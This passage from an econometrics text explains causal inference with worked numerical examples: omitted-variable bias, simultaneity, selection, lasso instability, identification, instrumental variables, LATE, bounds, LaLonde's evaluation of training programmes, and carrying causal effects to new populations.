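Coefficients can also change when the relationship is perfectly linear. Suppose that a child's test score y depends on weekly hours of tutoring x and weekly hours of parents' help z:

y = bx + cz + e

where e collects everything else and is uncorrelated with x and z. (To keep the algebra short, all variables are deviations from their averages.) A researcher has no data on parents' help and regresses scores on tutoring alone. In the population, the best linear prediction of z from x has some slope d, so z = dx + v, where the remainder v is uncorrelated with x. Putting this into the first equation gives:

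y = (b + cd)x + (cv + e)

Both terms in the last bracket are uncorrelated with x, so the short regression has a least-squares slope of b + cd. Here b is tutoring's own coefficient, and cd comes from the part of parents' help that tutoring predicts.

Suppose that in two towns an hour of tutoring adds b = 1 point and an hour of parents' help adds c = 2 points. In the first town, parents who pay for tutoring also tend to help more, so each extra hour of tutoring goes with an extra half hour of help. Then d = 0.5, and the slope is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. In the second town, parents pay for tutoring because they have no time to help, so d = −0.5 and the slope is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The regression doubles the value of tutoring in the first town and makes it look worthless in the second, although its effect is the same in both. Even with data on every child in both towns, the slopes would be exactly 2 and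 0.

Economists call this the omitted-variable bias formula. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician David Cox called it Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper by William Cochran, and a special case had appeared in Ronald Fisher's work in 1925. The formula also holds exactly in every sample when estimated coefficients replace the population ones, because it follows from linear algebra alone.

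For the same reason, the formula does not show which slope is the right one. Buja and colleagues reject the word "bias" for regressions that only describe associations. In their view, the slopes with and without z are two different quantities, and neither is truer. They recommend labelling each coefficient with the full list of variables in its regression, instead of writing β for both. That is fair for description, but the word "bias" makes sense once somebody has said which quantity they want. A teacher who wants to predict scores in the first town and knows only about tutoring should use the slope of 2. A charity that plans to hand out free tutoring, and expects parents to go on helping as before, needs the slope of 1. If it used 2, it would expect twice the actual benefit.

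The short and long slopes are equal if the omitted variable has a coefficient of zero (c = 0) or is uncorrelated with the included one (d = 0). They can also have opposite signs. If d were −1, the short slope on tutoring would be −1, even though tutoring still adds a point an hour. Berk and colleagues treat such a reversal as a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association changes direction when another variable is added to the analysis.

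### Simultaneity

In the fruit market from the first section, price and quantity determine each other. The market settles at a price of 20 + y/3 + w/3 and a quantity of 20 + y/3 − 2w/3, where y is now buyers' income and w is growers' wage costs. Suppose income and wage costs vary independently from season to season, with variances Vy and Vw.

The variance of the price is (Vy + Vw)/9. Income moves price and quantity in the same direction and wage costs move them in opposite directions, so their covariance is (Vy − 2Vw)/9. The slope from a regression of quantity on price is therefore:

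(Vy − 2Vw) / (Vy + Vw)

If Vy = 4 and Vw = 1, the slope is 2/5 = 0.4. If the variances are swapped, it is −7/5 = −1.4. In both cases the buyers' response to price is −2 and the growers' is 1, so neither regression recovers either value. A researcher with the first dataset might conclude that higher prices go with slightly higher sales. A researcher with the second might correctly conclude that demand falls as the price rises, but underestimate by how much.

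The formula is also a weighted average of the two structural slopes, with a weight of Vy/(Vy + Vw) on the growers' slope and the rest on the buyers'. When only buyers' income varies, the demand curve moves along a fixed supply curve, so every observed pair of price and quantity lies on the supply curve and the fitted slope is the growers'. When only wage costs vary, every pair lies on the demand curve. In most real markets both vary, and a longer record gives a more precise estimate of the average but doesn't separate the two slopes. The fitted Phillips curve in the previous section likewise flattened because better monetary policy changed the relative size of the shocks.

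The reweighting check can also fail to detect simultaneity. If income and wage costs are normally distributed, average quantity is an exactly linear function of price. Giving more weight to seasons with high prices would then leave the slope at 0.4, so the slope is well specified by Buja and colleagues' definition. But that definition covers only changes in how often each price occurs, with the distribution of quantity at each price held fixed. A change in the variance of income alters that distribution too, so a coefficient that passes the reweighting check can still change when the variance of income does.

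### Selection into the sample

Whether an observation is included in a dataset often depends on something related to the outcome. Suppose that half of the applicants to a college are good at mathematics, half are good at writing, and the two skills are unrelated. The college admits everyone who has at least one of them. The admitted students then fall into three equal groups: good at mathematics only, good at writing only, and good at both. Half of the students who are good at mathematics are also good at writing. All of the students who are not good at mathematics are good at writing, because the college would otherwise have rejected them. A regression of writing skill on mathematical skill, each scored 0 or 1, therefore has a slope of −0.5 among the admitted students and 0 among the applicants.

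Records on more students at the same college would confirm the slope of −0.5, but the slope also depends on the admissions rule. If the college began to admit half of the applicants with neither skill, the slope would change to about −0.17, even with the same applicants.

Selection does less harm when it depends only on the inputs. A survey that reaches too many rich households changes the distribution of income in the sample, but if average spending is a linear function of income, the slope stays the same. If the relationship is curved, the fitted slope changes for the reason already given. The college's rule does more harm because it depends on writing skill, the outcome in this regression, which changes the relationship between the inputs and the outcome in the sample.

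### Penalties and variable selection

Machine-learning methods are often designed to change coefficients. A model with many inputs can fit the noise in its training sample and then predict badly on new data. To prevent this, many methods minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on large coefficients. *Ridge regression* penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. The *lasso* penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so removes those variables from the model.

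In ridge regression with a single input and a penalty of λ times the squared slope, the population slope is Cov(X, Y)/(Var(X) + λ). Suppose the true relationship is a straight line with a slope of 2, and λ = 1. The ridge slope is 1 if X has a variance of 1, and 1.5 if X has a variance of 3. The coefficient depends on the input distribution even though the linear model is correct. Buja and colleagues point out that this dependence would disappear only if the penalty changed in proportion to the spread of the inputs. More data does not bring the slope back to 2 while the penalty stays at 1, although analysts often use smaller penalties on larger samples.

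With the lasso, the data also determine which variables receive a nonzero coefficient. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, examined this using 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They predicted the logarithm of each home's value from 150 variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area. When they trained on 10,000 homes and tested on the other 41,808, the lasso explained 43.3% of the variance in the test homes, compared with 41.7% for ordinary least squares and 45.5% for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

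Mullainathan and Spiess then divided all the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted a separate lasso to each. They used the same penalty every time so that differences in tuning could not explain differences between the models. Each model left out more than half of the variables, but the models left out different ones, and few variables showed a stable pattern across the groups. The models were still about equally accurate. The groups were random parts of one survey, so differences between populations cannot explain why the models left out different variables.

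This happens because many of the variables are close substitutes. A large house usually has many rooms, so a model can predict its value from either the floor area or the number of rooms. Suppose that y = x + z, where x and z each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. A model that drops z and gives x a coefficient of 1.95 still explains 97.5% of the variance in y. (The 1.95 is the omitted-variable formula again, with b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0.95.) The penalty can lead the lasso to drop one of two variables this similar, and small accidents of the sample can decide which one. A lasso in the house-price exercise left out the number of dining rooms, but that is poor evidence that dining rooms do not affect the price.

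Some of this instability is sampling noise that would fade in a large enough sample. With a fixed penalty, the lasso coefficients would converge, but their values would still depend on the penalty and on how the inputs are correlated. Peng Zhao and Bin Yu showed in 2006 that the lasso can identify the relevant variables if there are few of them and the irrelevant ones are not too closely related to them. House characteristics are unlikely to meet that condition.

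Which substitute the model picks hardly matters for prediction within the same population, but it matters a great deal if the correlation changes. Suppose builders switch to open-plan designs, and x and z become unrelated while y is still x + z. A model that uses both variables with coefficients of 1 still predicts perfectly. The model that uses only x, with its coefficient of 1.95, now explains about 5% of the variance. The two models were almost equally accurate on the old data, so their accuracy there was of little use for predicting how much they would differ on the new houses.

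## How a causal parameter is identified

In the fruit market, regressing quantity on price did not recover the buyers' response of −2. To recover it, a researcher needs knowledge beyond the prices and quantities. A parameter is *identified* if the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, allows only one value for it.

Of Koopmans's two steps of inference, more data improves only the first, from the sample to the distribution. To show why it cannot help with the second, from the distribution to the structural equations, Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Suppose researchers record prices and quantities, but not buyers' income y or growers' wage costs w. The prankster takes two thirds of the demand equation, q = 60 − 2p + y, adds one third of the supply equation, q = p − w, and presents the sum as the demand equation:

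q = 40 − p + (2y − w)/3

The slope is now −1 instead of −2, but any season that satisfies both true equations also satisfies this one. For example, in the earlier season with y = 6, w = 3, a price of 23 and a quantity of 20, the false equation gives 40 − 23 + 3 = 20. Its slope has the right sign for demand, and researchers who cannot see y and w would take the last term for an ordinary disturbance. More seasons of data would not reveal that the equation is false. If the researchers knew that shifts in demand were unrelated to shifts in supply, they could rule out some of these mixtures, but they could not learn that from prices and quantities alone.

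Koopmans calls two structures *equivalent* if they generate the same distribution of the data. A parameter is identifiable within a model if it has the same value in every equivalent structure that the model permits. The demand slope is not identifiable because it is −2 in the true structure and −1 in the prankster's.

Suppose the researchers also record wage costs, w, and assume that buyers do not respond to them directly. Every mixture of the supply and demand equations, including the prankster's, contains w, which does not belong in a demand equation. Only the true demand equation omits w, so its slope is identified. Koopmans notes that this works only if the extra variable actually affects supply. The supply slope is still not identified, because a mixture of the two equations has the same form as the supply equation. To identify it, the researchers would need a variable that shifts demand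 but not supply, such as buyers' income.

### Identification and estimation

In *Identification*, Schrimpf (2025) calls a parameter identified if some known function turns the distribution of the data into the parameter's value. Estimation is the separate problem of approximating that value from a finite sample. Identification has to come first because, as Lewbel (2018) points out in *The Identification Zoo*, we cannot hope to find an estimator that converges to an unidentified parameter as the sample grows.

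A trial that assigns a drug to 20 patients by coin toss identifies the drug's average effect but estimates it imprecisely. A register of ten million patients, whose doctors chose the drug for unrecorded reasons, gives a very precise estimate of the difference between treated and untreated patients, but that difference may not be the drug's effect.

Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Causality and Econometrics*, add that researchers have to define a causal effect before they can identify it. They take the equation Y = βT + U, where T might be hours of training, Y earnings, and U everything unobserved that affects earnings. The same equation can describe several different causal relationships. If T and U are independent, least squares recovers β. If motivation is part of U and leads people to train, or if some hidden factor affects both training and motivation, β is still the effect of training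 with U held fixed, but least squares gives a different number. If training itself raises motivation, least squares combines its direct effect on earnings with its effect through motivation.

### Randomisation

Let Y(1) be what a person would earn after a training course and Y(0) what the same person would earn without it. These are the person's *potential outcomes*, and the causal effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both. Let T be 1 for people who take the course and 0 for the rest, and let E stand for a population average, with any condition after a vertical bar. If a coin toss decides who takes the course, then:

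E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]
= E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0]
= E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The second line follows because the earnings we observe are Y(1) for trainees and Y(0) for everyone else. The third follows because a coin toss is unrelated to what people would earn in either case, so the average Y(1) among trainees is the average Y(1) in the whole population, and likewise for Y(0) among the others. The last line is the average causal effect.

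The last step fails when people choose whether to enrol in training. Suppose that training adds $1,000 to everyone's earnings, and that without it those who enrol would earn $8,000 on average and those who do not would earn $12,000. The difference in means is then $9,000 − $12,000 = −$3,000, which is the $1,000 effect plus the −$4,000 gap that would exist without training. Assigning people by coin toss would spread both kinds of people evenly over the two groups, and the difference would be $1,000.

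Problems that arise after random assignment can still bias an experiment's results. If trainees who fail to find work stop answering the researchers' letters, the course will look better than it is. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, list two further assumptions. The treatment must be the same for everyone who gets it, and one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Vaccines often violate the second assumption, because vaccinated people also protect their unvaccinated neighbours. Lewbel counts assumptions about how data arise as part of a model, and concludes that identification requires a model even in a pure experiment.

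### Adjustment for common causes

Doctors usually give a treatment to the patients who seem to need it most. Suppose that 90% of treated patients and 80% of untreated patients recover if their illness is mild, and that 50% and 40% recover if it is severe. The treatment goes with ten percentage points more recovery at either level of severity. But 80% of the treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20% of the untreated. The overall recovery rates are:

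Treated: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

Untreated: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

The raw difference is −0.14, so the treatment appears to do harm. The two averages give different weights to mild and severe cases. Adjustment gives both the same weights, namely the share of each severity level L in the whole population:

effect = Σ P(L = l) × { E[Y | T = 1, L = l] − E[Y | T = 0, L = l] }

where the sum runs over the levels l. If the two groups are equally large, half of all patients are severe cases, and the adjusted effect is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.10.

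This is the causal effect if, among patients of equal severity, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes, an assumption called *unconfoundedness*. We can then repeat the argument for the coin toss within each level of severity and average the results. The assumption fails if doctors also consider something that affects recovery but is missing from the records, such as how frail a patient looks. We cannot test the assumption directly from the data, because they never include the recovery that treated patients would have had without treatment.

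The formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that every level of severity includes both treated and untreated patients. If doctors treated all severe cases, there would be no untreated severe patients for comparison. A regression could still produce an estimate by extending a curve fitted to the mild cases, but the estimate would depend on the curve's assumed shape.

It may seem safest to adjust for every variable in the records, but adjusting for a common effect of treatment and outcome creates a bias where there was none. Suppose a coin toss assigns a drug that does nothing, so that half the patients recover with or without it. A follow-up clinic then sees patients at these rates:

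| | Recovered | Still ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 50% | 90% |
| Untreated | 10% | 50% |

Among patients who visit the clinic, the recovery rate is 50/140 = 0.36 for the treated and 10/60 = 0.17 for the untreated. Among those who do not visit, it is 50/60 = 0.83 for the treated and 90/140 = 0.64 for the untreated. The difference is 0.19 in both groups, so the adjustment formula gives a useless drug an effect of +0.19, whereas the raw difference was correctly zero. This happens because clinic visits depend on both the drug and the illness, just as admission in the college example depended on both skills and made them look related. An untreated patient who visits the clinic is probably there because of the illness, whereas a treated patient may be there because of the drug.

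A *causal graph*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means a direct effect, makes it easier to decide what to adjust for. Severity has arrows to both treatment and recovery, and the clinic visit has arrows from treatment and recovery. The *backdoor criterion*, as Wang and colleagues state it, gives two conditions for a valid set of adjustment variables. None of them may be an effect of the treatment, direct or indirect, and together they must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Severity satisfies both conditions, and the clinic visit fails the first. The criterion is reliable only if the graph is correct, and the analyst has to draw the graph from knowledge of how doctors and clinics work.

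### Instrumental variables

If important common causes are missing from the records, a researcher may still be able to use an *instrument*, a variable that moves the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. In the fruit market, the growers' wage costs are an instrument for the effect of price on demand. An extra dollar of wage costs changes the quantity sold by −2/3 and the price by 1/3. Both numbers are reduced-form coefficients, which Koopmans notes are always identified. Their ratio is

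(−2/3) / (1/3) = −2

which is the demand slope. To see why, take the covariance of each side of the demand equation with w:

Cov(q, w) = −2 Cov(p, w) + Cov(y, w)

If buyers' income is unrelated to growers' wage costs, the last term is zero, and dividing by Cov(p, w) leaves −2. The researcher doesn't need any data on income.

Philip Wright published this solution in an appendix to a 1928 book. Lewbel recounts that in 1915 Wright had recognised that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. Some people suspected that Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist who had invented causal path diagrams, had written the appendix. James Stock and Francesco Trebbi compared the two men's writing styles statistically and concluded that Philip wrote it.

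The same division works for the job-training lottery, in which some winners did not attend. If winning a place raises average earnings by $600 and attendance by 60 percentage points, the effect of attending is 600/0.6 = $1,000, provided that it is the same for everyone. (If it varies from person to person, the ratio is an average over only some of them.)

The crucial assumption is the *exclusion restriction*, that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose the fruit pickers buy fruit themselves, and each extra dollar of wage costs raises demand by half a crate, so the demand equation becomes q = 60 − 2p + y + 0.5w. In the new equilibrium, an extra dollar of wage costs raises the price by 0.5 and lowers the quantity by 0.5. The ratio of the quantity change to the price change is −1, half the size of the true slope, −2. The researcher cannot test for this problem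 with a single instrument. Koopmans observed that one can test an exclusion when the equation is identified without it, but the demand equation is not identified without this one.

A *weak* instrument barely moves the treatment, so the ratio has a denominator close to zero. In any sample, income and wage costs will be slightly correlated by chance. Suppose their sample covariance is 0.03. If the sample covariance of price and wage costs is 0.3, the estimated slope is −2 + 0.03/0.3 = −1.9. If the covariance of price and wage costs is only 0.03, the estimate is −1. A larger sample reduces this error, but it does not reduce the bias from violating the exclusion restriction, which a weak instrument also magnifies.

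Researchers usually check an instrument's strength with the *first-stage F-statistic*. With one instrument, F is the square of the ratio of the instrument's coefficient to its standard error in a regression of the treatment on the instrument. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) credits Staiger and Stock (1997) with the rule of thumb that an instrument is weak if F is below 10. With a weak instrument, the standard estimator is biased and its confidence intervals are unreliable, according to *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021). Later work set a stricter threshold of 16.38 for a single instrument. Many researchers therefore abandon a study if F is too low, but *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) shows that this screening makes the errors in the usual significance tests worse. Some of the remaining studies have a high F by chance.

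### Three notations for the same assumptions

Researchers express these assumptions in potential outcomes, causal graphs or structural equations. In potential outcomes, the exclusion restriction in the fruit market means that the quantity buyers want at a given price is the same whatever the growers' wage costs. In a graph, it means that there is no arrow from wage costs to the quantity demanded, and in structural equations, that w is missing from the demand equation. An intervention that sets a treatment also has a matching form in each framework. Researchers use the potential outcome for that treatment, delete the graph's arrows into the treatment, or replace the treatment's structural equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. This last operation relies on the autonomy that Haavelmo described.

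Wang and colleagues regard potential outcomes, graphs and the econometric approach as complementary and often translatable into one another. Potential outcomes suit studies in which researchers know how the treatment was assigned but cannot model everything that produces the outcome. Graphs are convenient for choosing adjustment variables. Heckman and Pinto disagree, and treat potential outcomes and graphs as approximations to the econometric approach. They object that potential outcomes do not easily accommodate restrictions from economic theory, and that the rules for calculating with graphs cannot use some of the assumptions that modern instrumental-variable analysis needs. For randomisation and simple adjustment, all three approaches give the same answer. The objection matters more for a market, where price and quantity determine each other, because the standard graph does not allow loops.

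### When the assumptions give only a range

A parameter is *partially identified* when no defensible assumptions identify it but the data still exclude some values. Charles Manski derived the basic result for causal effects in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that his method fills in unobserved outcomes with their most extreme possible values.

If nobody had recorded severity in the patient example, the data would still put bounds on the average effect of treatment. Half the patients were treated, and 58% of them recovered. If doctors had treated everyone, the other half could have recovered at any rate from 0 to 1, so the overall recovery rate would have been between 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29 and 0.29 + 0.5 = 0.79. Of the untreated half, 72% recovered, so by the same reasoning the rate with no treatment would have been between 0.36 and 0.86. The average effect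 is therefore between 0.29 − 0.86 = −0.57 and 0.79 − 0.36 = 0.43.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so it can't show whether a treatment helps. But it rules out half of the values that were possible before anyone collected data, and further assumptions can narrow it. The table shows how much each assumption narrows it on its own.

| Added assumption | Range for the average effect |
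|---|---|
| None | −0.57 to 0.43 |
| A second hospital, which treats 90% of its patients and sees 70% of those recover, has patients like these | −0.23 to 0.37 |
| The treatment harms nobody | 0 to 0.43 |
| Severity is the only common cause, and the records include it | 0.10 |

The second hospital acts as an instrument. If all its patients were treated, its recovery rate would be between 0.63 and 0.73. If its patients are like those at the first hospital, this narrower range applies there too.

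*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting results in this way so that readers can see how much of a conclusion comes from each assumption. A reader who doubts that severity is the only common cause can then use a wider range instead of rejecting the whole study. But Imbens warns against publishing only bounds, because two datasets can produce the same bounds even when only one of them contains clear evidence that the treatment helps some group of people.

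### LaLonde's test

Researchers who adjust for common causes seldom find out whether they were right. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, was able to check by using a randomised experiment. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave disadvantaged Americans a job for 9 to 18 months, choosing participants at random from qualified applicants. Men in the programme earned $886 more in 1978 than those in the control group, and women earned $851 more in 1979 (all in 1982 dollars). Only 72% of the participants and 68% of the controls scheduled for an interview after 27 months completed it, but LaLonde judged that any resulting bias was probably small.

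LaLonde then set the control group aside and estimated the effect as an economist without an experiment would have. He took comparison groups from two national surveys and used standard regressions to adjust for differences between these groups and the participants. The table gives some of the results for men.

| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Adjusted for all variables, including earlier earnings |
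|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | $886 | $798 | $662 |
| Household heads in the first survey | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | −$1,228 |
| Men in the second survey | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | −$805 |
| Poor, unemployed men in the second survey | −$1,300 | $224 | $1,466 |

With the experimental controls, the estimates hardly depended on the method. With the survey groups, the estimates for men ranged from −$15,578 to $1,714 depending on the method, and the usual statistical checks did not reliably identify the accurate ones. One group of women from the first survey closely resembled the experimental controls, even in their earnings before the programme. But using them as the comparison group gave an adjusted effect of $2,915, more than three times the experimental figure of $861.

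Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were known and compared participants with survey members who had a similar *propensity score*, the estimated probability of being in the programme given their characteristics. Their estimates came close to the experimental estimate. But restricting the sample had raised the experimental effect from $886 to $1,794. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists a third figure, $2,748, for men who entered the experiment early.

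Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data with modern methods. The experimental and survey groups overlapped very little. The men in LaLonde's experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two surveys had earned about $19,000 and $14,000. Imbens and Xu therefore first discarded people who had no counterpart in the other group, after which most methods produced similar estimates. With the second survey, these centred on $1,911, the experimental estimate for the remaining men. With the first survey, they were all negative, compared with an experimental estimate of $306, but the samples were too small to establish a difference.

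Imbens and Xu also ran a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there cannot be one. They estimated the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The experimental data gave an estimate of roughly zero, but every method that used the survey data gave a large negative estimate, even after the trimming. So participants and survey members with similar records still differed in ways that mattered for earnings, at least without adjustment for 1975 earnings. Imbens and Xu suggest that the well-known success with the second survey may have made researchers overconfident. The agreement between methods shows that they estimated the same adjusted difference well, but that difference is a causal effect only if unconfoundedness holds.

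Newer comparisons use much more data, with similarly mixed results. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random set of computers while other users could opt in. For a general measure of performance, careful adjustment of the opt-in data recovered the experimental effect. For the outcome that the feature targeted, the best methods estimated a 54% decline when the true decline was 43%. A common sensitivity check did not detect this error, because it tests only whether a plausible hidden cause could have reduced the effect to zero, and the effect was too strong for that.

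Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, compared the results of 37 randomised trials of training programmes with estimates from the tax records of American adults. They used machine learning to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme. The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the trial results. Their typical error due to bias was $1,717 a year, compared with $4,485 for LaLonde's regression method and $3,960 for Dehejia and Wahba's method on the same trials. Their total error, including sampling noise, was $2,073, slightly below the $2,126 for the trials, which had far fewer people.

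Larger samples alone barely reduced the older methods' errors. The improvement came from longer work histories and models flexible enough to use them. This fits Koopmans's argument, because work histories capture common causes that the old surveys missed, while adding more people with the same few variables does not. Chetty and colleagues use the trials to measure how badly unconfoundedness fails, rather than assuming that it holds. They then assume that the errors for a new programme will be of similar size, which they consider credible only for similar programmes and populations. They contrast their result with a 2023 study of Facebook advertisements, in which similar methods remained badly biased despite very large samples. Facebook had chosen who saw the advertisements using bidding information that the researchers did not have.

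## When causal effects differ between populations

A causal effect can be correctly identified in one population and still be different in another. Suppose a summer reading course raises test scores by 10 points for pupils with few books at home (type A) and by 2 points for pupils with many (type B). In a town where the two types are equally common, a large randomized trial will find an average effect of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. In a town where only 20% of pupils are type A, the same trial will find 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. Neither trial is biased, and the averages differ only because the towns have different mixes of pupils, since the course has the same effect on each type in both towns.

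In the tutoring example, the effect of tutoring was the same across towns, but the slopes differed because the regression left out parents' help. In the reading example, nothing is left out, and the average effect itself differs between populations. A parameter can therefore be causal without being structural with respect to a change of population. The stable numbers in the reading example are 10 and 2, while 6 and 3.6 are weighted averages of them.

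An effect that varies between patients on one scale is sometimes constant on another. If a drug halves every patient's risk of a heart attack, it lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for patients who start at 20% and by 2 points for those who start at 4%. The difference in risk varies between patients, but the ratio of treated to untreated risk is always one half. A researcher predicting the drug's effect at a new hospital would therefore do better to use the ratio than the difference. Some effects, however, may not be constant on any scale.

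### The local average treatment effect

Differences between people matter even more when researchers use an instrument. In the job-training lottery, dividing the effect of winning on earnings by its effect on attendance gave $1,000, but this is not each person's effect if training helps some people more than others. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) shows what the ratio means when effects differ.

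Suppose the reading course charges a fee, and a lottery waives it for some families. Each pupil belongs to one of four groups:

| | Would attend with the waiver | Would not attend with the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Would attend without it | Always-taker | Defier |
| Would not attend without it | Complier | Never-taker |

The *local average treatment effect* (LATE) is the average effect of the course on the compliers. The ratio equals the LATE under four assumptions:

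- *Independence*: the lottery result is unrelated to the scores pupils would get with or without the course, and to which of the four groups they belong to.
- *Exclusion*: the waiver affects scores only through attendance. This would fail if families who would have paid anyway spent the saved fee on a tutor.
- *Relevance*: the waiver changes average attendance.
- *Monotonicity*: the waiver does not lead anyone to stay away, so there are no defiers.

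To derive the result, let Z be 1 for lottery winners and 0 for the rest, and let T be 1 for pupils who attend. Winning does not change the attendance of always-takers and never-takers, so by the exclusion assumption it does not change their scores either. It gives compliers the effect of the course and takes that effect away from defiers. Because the lottery is random, comparing winners with losers gives:

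E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = (share of compliers × their average effect) − (share of defiers × their average effect)

E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0] = share of compliers − share of defiers

If there are no defiers, dividing the first line by the second leaves the average effect on compliers.

In the town where the two types are equally common, suppose the waiver raises attendance by 40 percentage points among type A but not at all among type B, whose parents can easily afford the fee. Overall attendance rises by 20 points and average scores by 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the ratio is 2/0.2 = 10. Suppose the town instead sends a random half of families a long leaflet about the course, which only type-B parents read, and type-B attendance rises by 40 points. Overall attendance again rises by 20 points, but average scores rise by only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the ratio is 2. Both instruments are valid, and the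 pupils and the course are the same, but the first estimate is five times the second and neither equals the town's average effect of 6. An instrument that raised attendance by 30 points among type A and 10 points among type B would give 8.

Two valid instruments can therefore give different answers. When a single instrument takes several values, such as different sizes of discount, Imbens and Angrist show that the standard estimator gives a weighted average of the LATEs for pairs of neighbouring values. Changing how many families receive each discount can then change the estimate, even if the discounts affect everyone as before.

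Without monotonicity, the ratio can have the wrong sign. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a programme. Suppose two officials screen applicants to the reading course, and chance decides which official sees each applicant. Of all applicants, 30% would be accepted only by the second official, and these are all type B. Another 10% would be accepted only by the first, and these are all type A. Moving from the first official to the second raises attendance by 20 percentage points and changes average scores by 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.4. The ratio is −2, although the course helps every pupil who takes it.

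Monotonicity is easier to believe in the best-known application, Joshua Angrist's 1990 study of how military service affected the later earnings of American men. The instrument was the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which gave each date of birth a number and called up men with low numbers first. Probably few men would have served with a high number but not with a low one. The compliers are the men who would have served only with a low number. True volunteers would have served whatever their number, and some men would not have served with any number. Girard and Guyonvarch (2024) point out in *Bridging Methodologies* that Angrist had already warned in his study that the estimate might not hold for true volunteers. Researchers cannot identify individual compliers, because the records do not show whether a man who served with a low number would have volunteered with a high one. Under the four assumptions,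 they can still use the data to learn about the compliers as a group, including their number and the average effect of service on their earnings.

### Carrying an effect to a new population

The simplest way to predict an effect in a new population is to reweight the effects found in the old one:

effect in new population = Σ P*(type) × effect for that type

where P* is the share of each type in the new population. With 20% type A, this turns the first town's results into the second town's 3.6 without a new trial.

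The calculation requires researchers to know which traits modify the effect and to have measured them in both towns. Every type in the new town must also have taken part in the original trial. Above all, the effect within each type must be the same in both towns. If the second town's libraries already lend books to families that own few, the course might add only 5 points for type A, and the average effect would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6. Researchers could not detect this difference by randomising the first trial or making it larger.

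From 2011 onwards, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out general conditions for carrying causal effects from one population to another, a problem they call *transportability*. They start from a causal graph and mark each variable whose mechanism or distribution may differ between the two populations. Researchers can reweight by a set of traits measured before treatment if the graph shows that, among people with the same traits and the same treatment set by intervention, the outcome does not depend on which population they come from.

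The graph also shows when reweighting would be a mistake. Suppose the second town records only 20% of its pupils as type A because its survey counts magazines as books, although its pupils are just like those in the first town. Reweighting by the recorded shares would give 3.6, but the correct answer is 6. In the graph, the mark belongs on the survey record, which does not affect test scores, rather than on the number of books at home.

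Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both populations, and researchers cannot check this from the graph. Heckman and Pinto dismiss this work in a footnote as a reinvention of econometric forecasting "without any fresh insights". The basic idea is close to Haavelmo's autonomy, but the survey example suggests that the graphs add a definite procedure for deciding which traits to reweight by.

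A structural model is another way to carry an effect over. Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, considers a price cap in a model where richer households respond differently to price. A one-dollar rise in the cap changes average purchases in a state by

β₁ + β₂ × average income

where β₁ and β₂ are structural parameters, the same in every state. If β₁ = −6 and β₂ = 0.05 per thousand dollars of income, the effect is −4 units in a state with an average income of $40,000 and −2 units in a state with $80,000. The causal effect halves although neither structural parameter has changed.

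Imbens then supposes that officials in California have a randomised experiment from Tennessee and a demand model fitted to non-experimental data from Connecticut. The experiment gives an unbiased estimate, but for Tennessee rather than California. The officials can adjust the model to Californian incomes, but its coefficients may be biased. Imbens suggests first using the Connecticut model to predict the Tennessee result. If the prediction is accurate, the officials have more reason to use the model for California. If the prediction is wrong, the model is inadequate, but this doesn't weaken the experimental evidence. More experiments in states unlike Tennessee would show how much the effect varies. More non-experimental studies might help less, because they could all share the same kind of bias.

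### Marginal treatment effects

Reweighting cannot adjust for unrecorded traits, such as how keen a family is on the course. This matters a great deal if keen families also gain more from it. In *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Heckman and Vytlacil approach the problem with the *marginal treatment effect*.

Rank all pupils by their reluctance to attend, from u = 0 for the keenest to u = 1 for the most reluctant. If the fee and other incentives lead 40% of pupils to attend, these are the pupils with u below 0.4. The marginal treatment effect at u is the average effect for pupils at that rank. Suppose it is 10 − 8u, so that the keenest gain 10 points and the most reluctant gain 2. Other causal effects are averages of this curve over different ranges:

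| Effect | Range of u | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all pupils | 0 to 1 | 6 |
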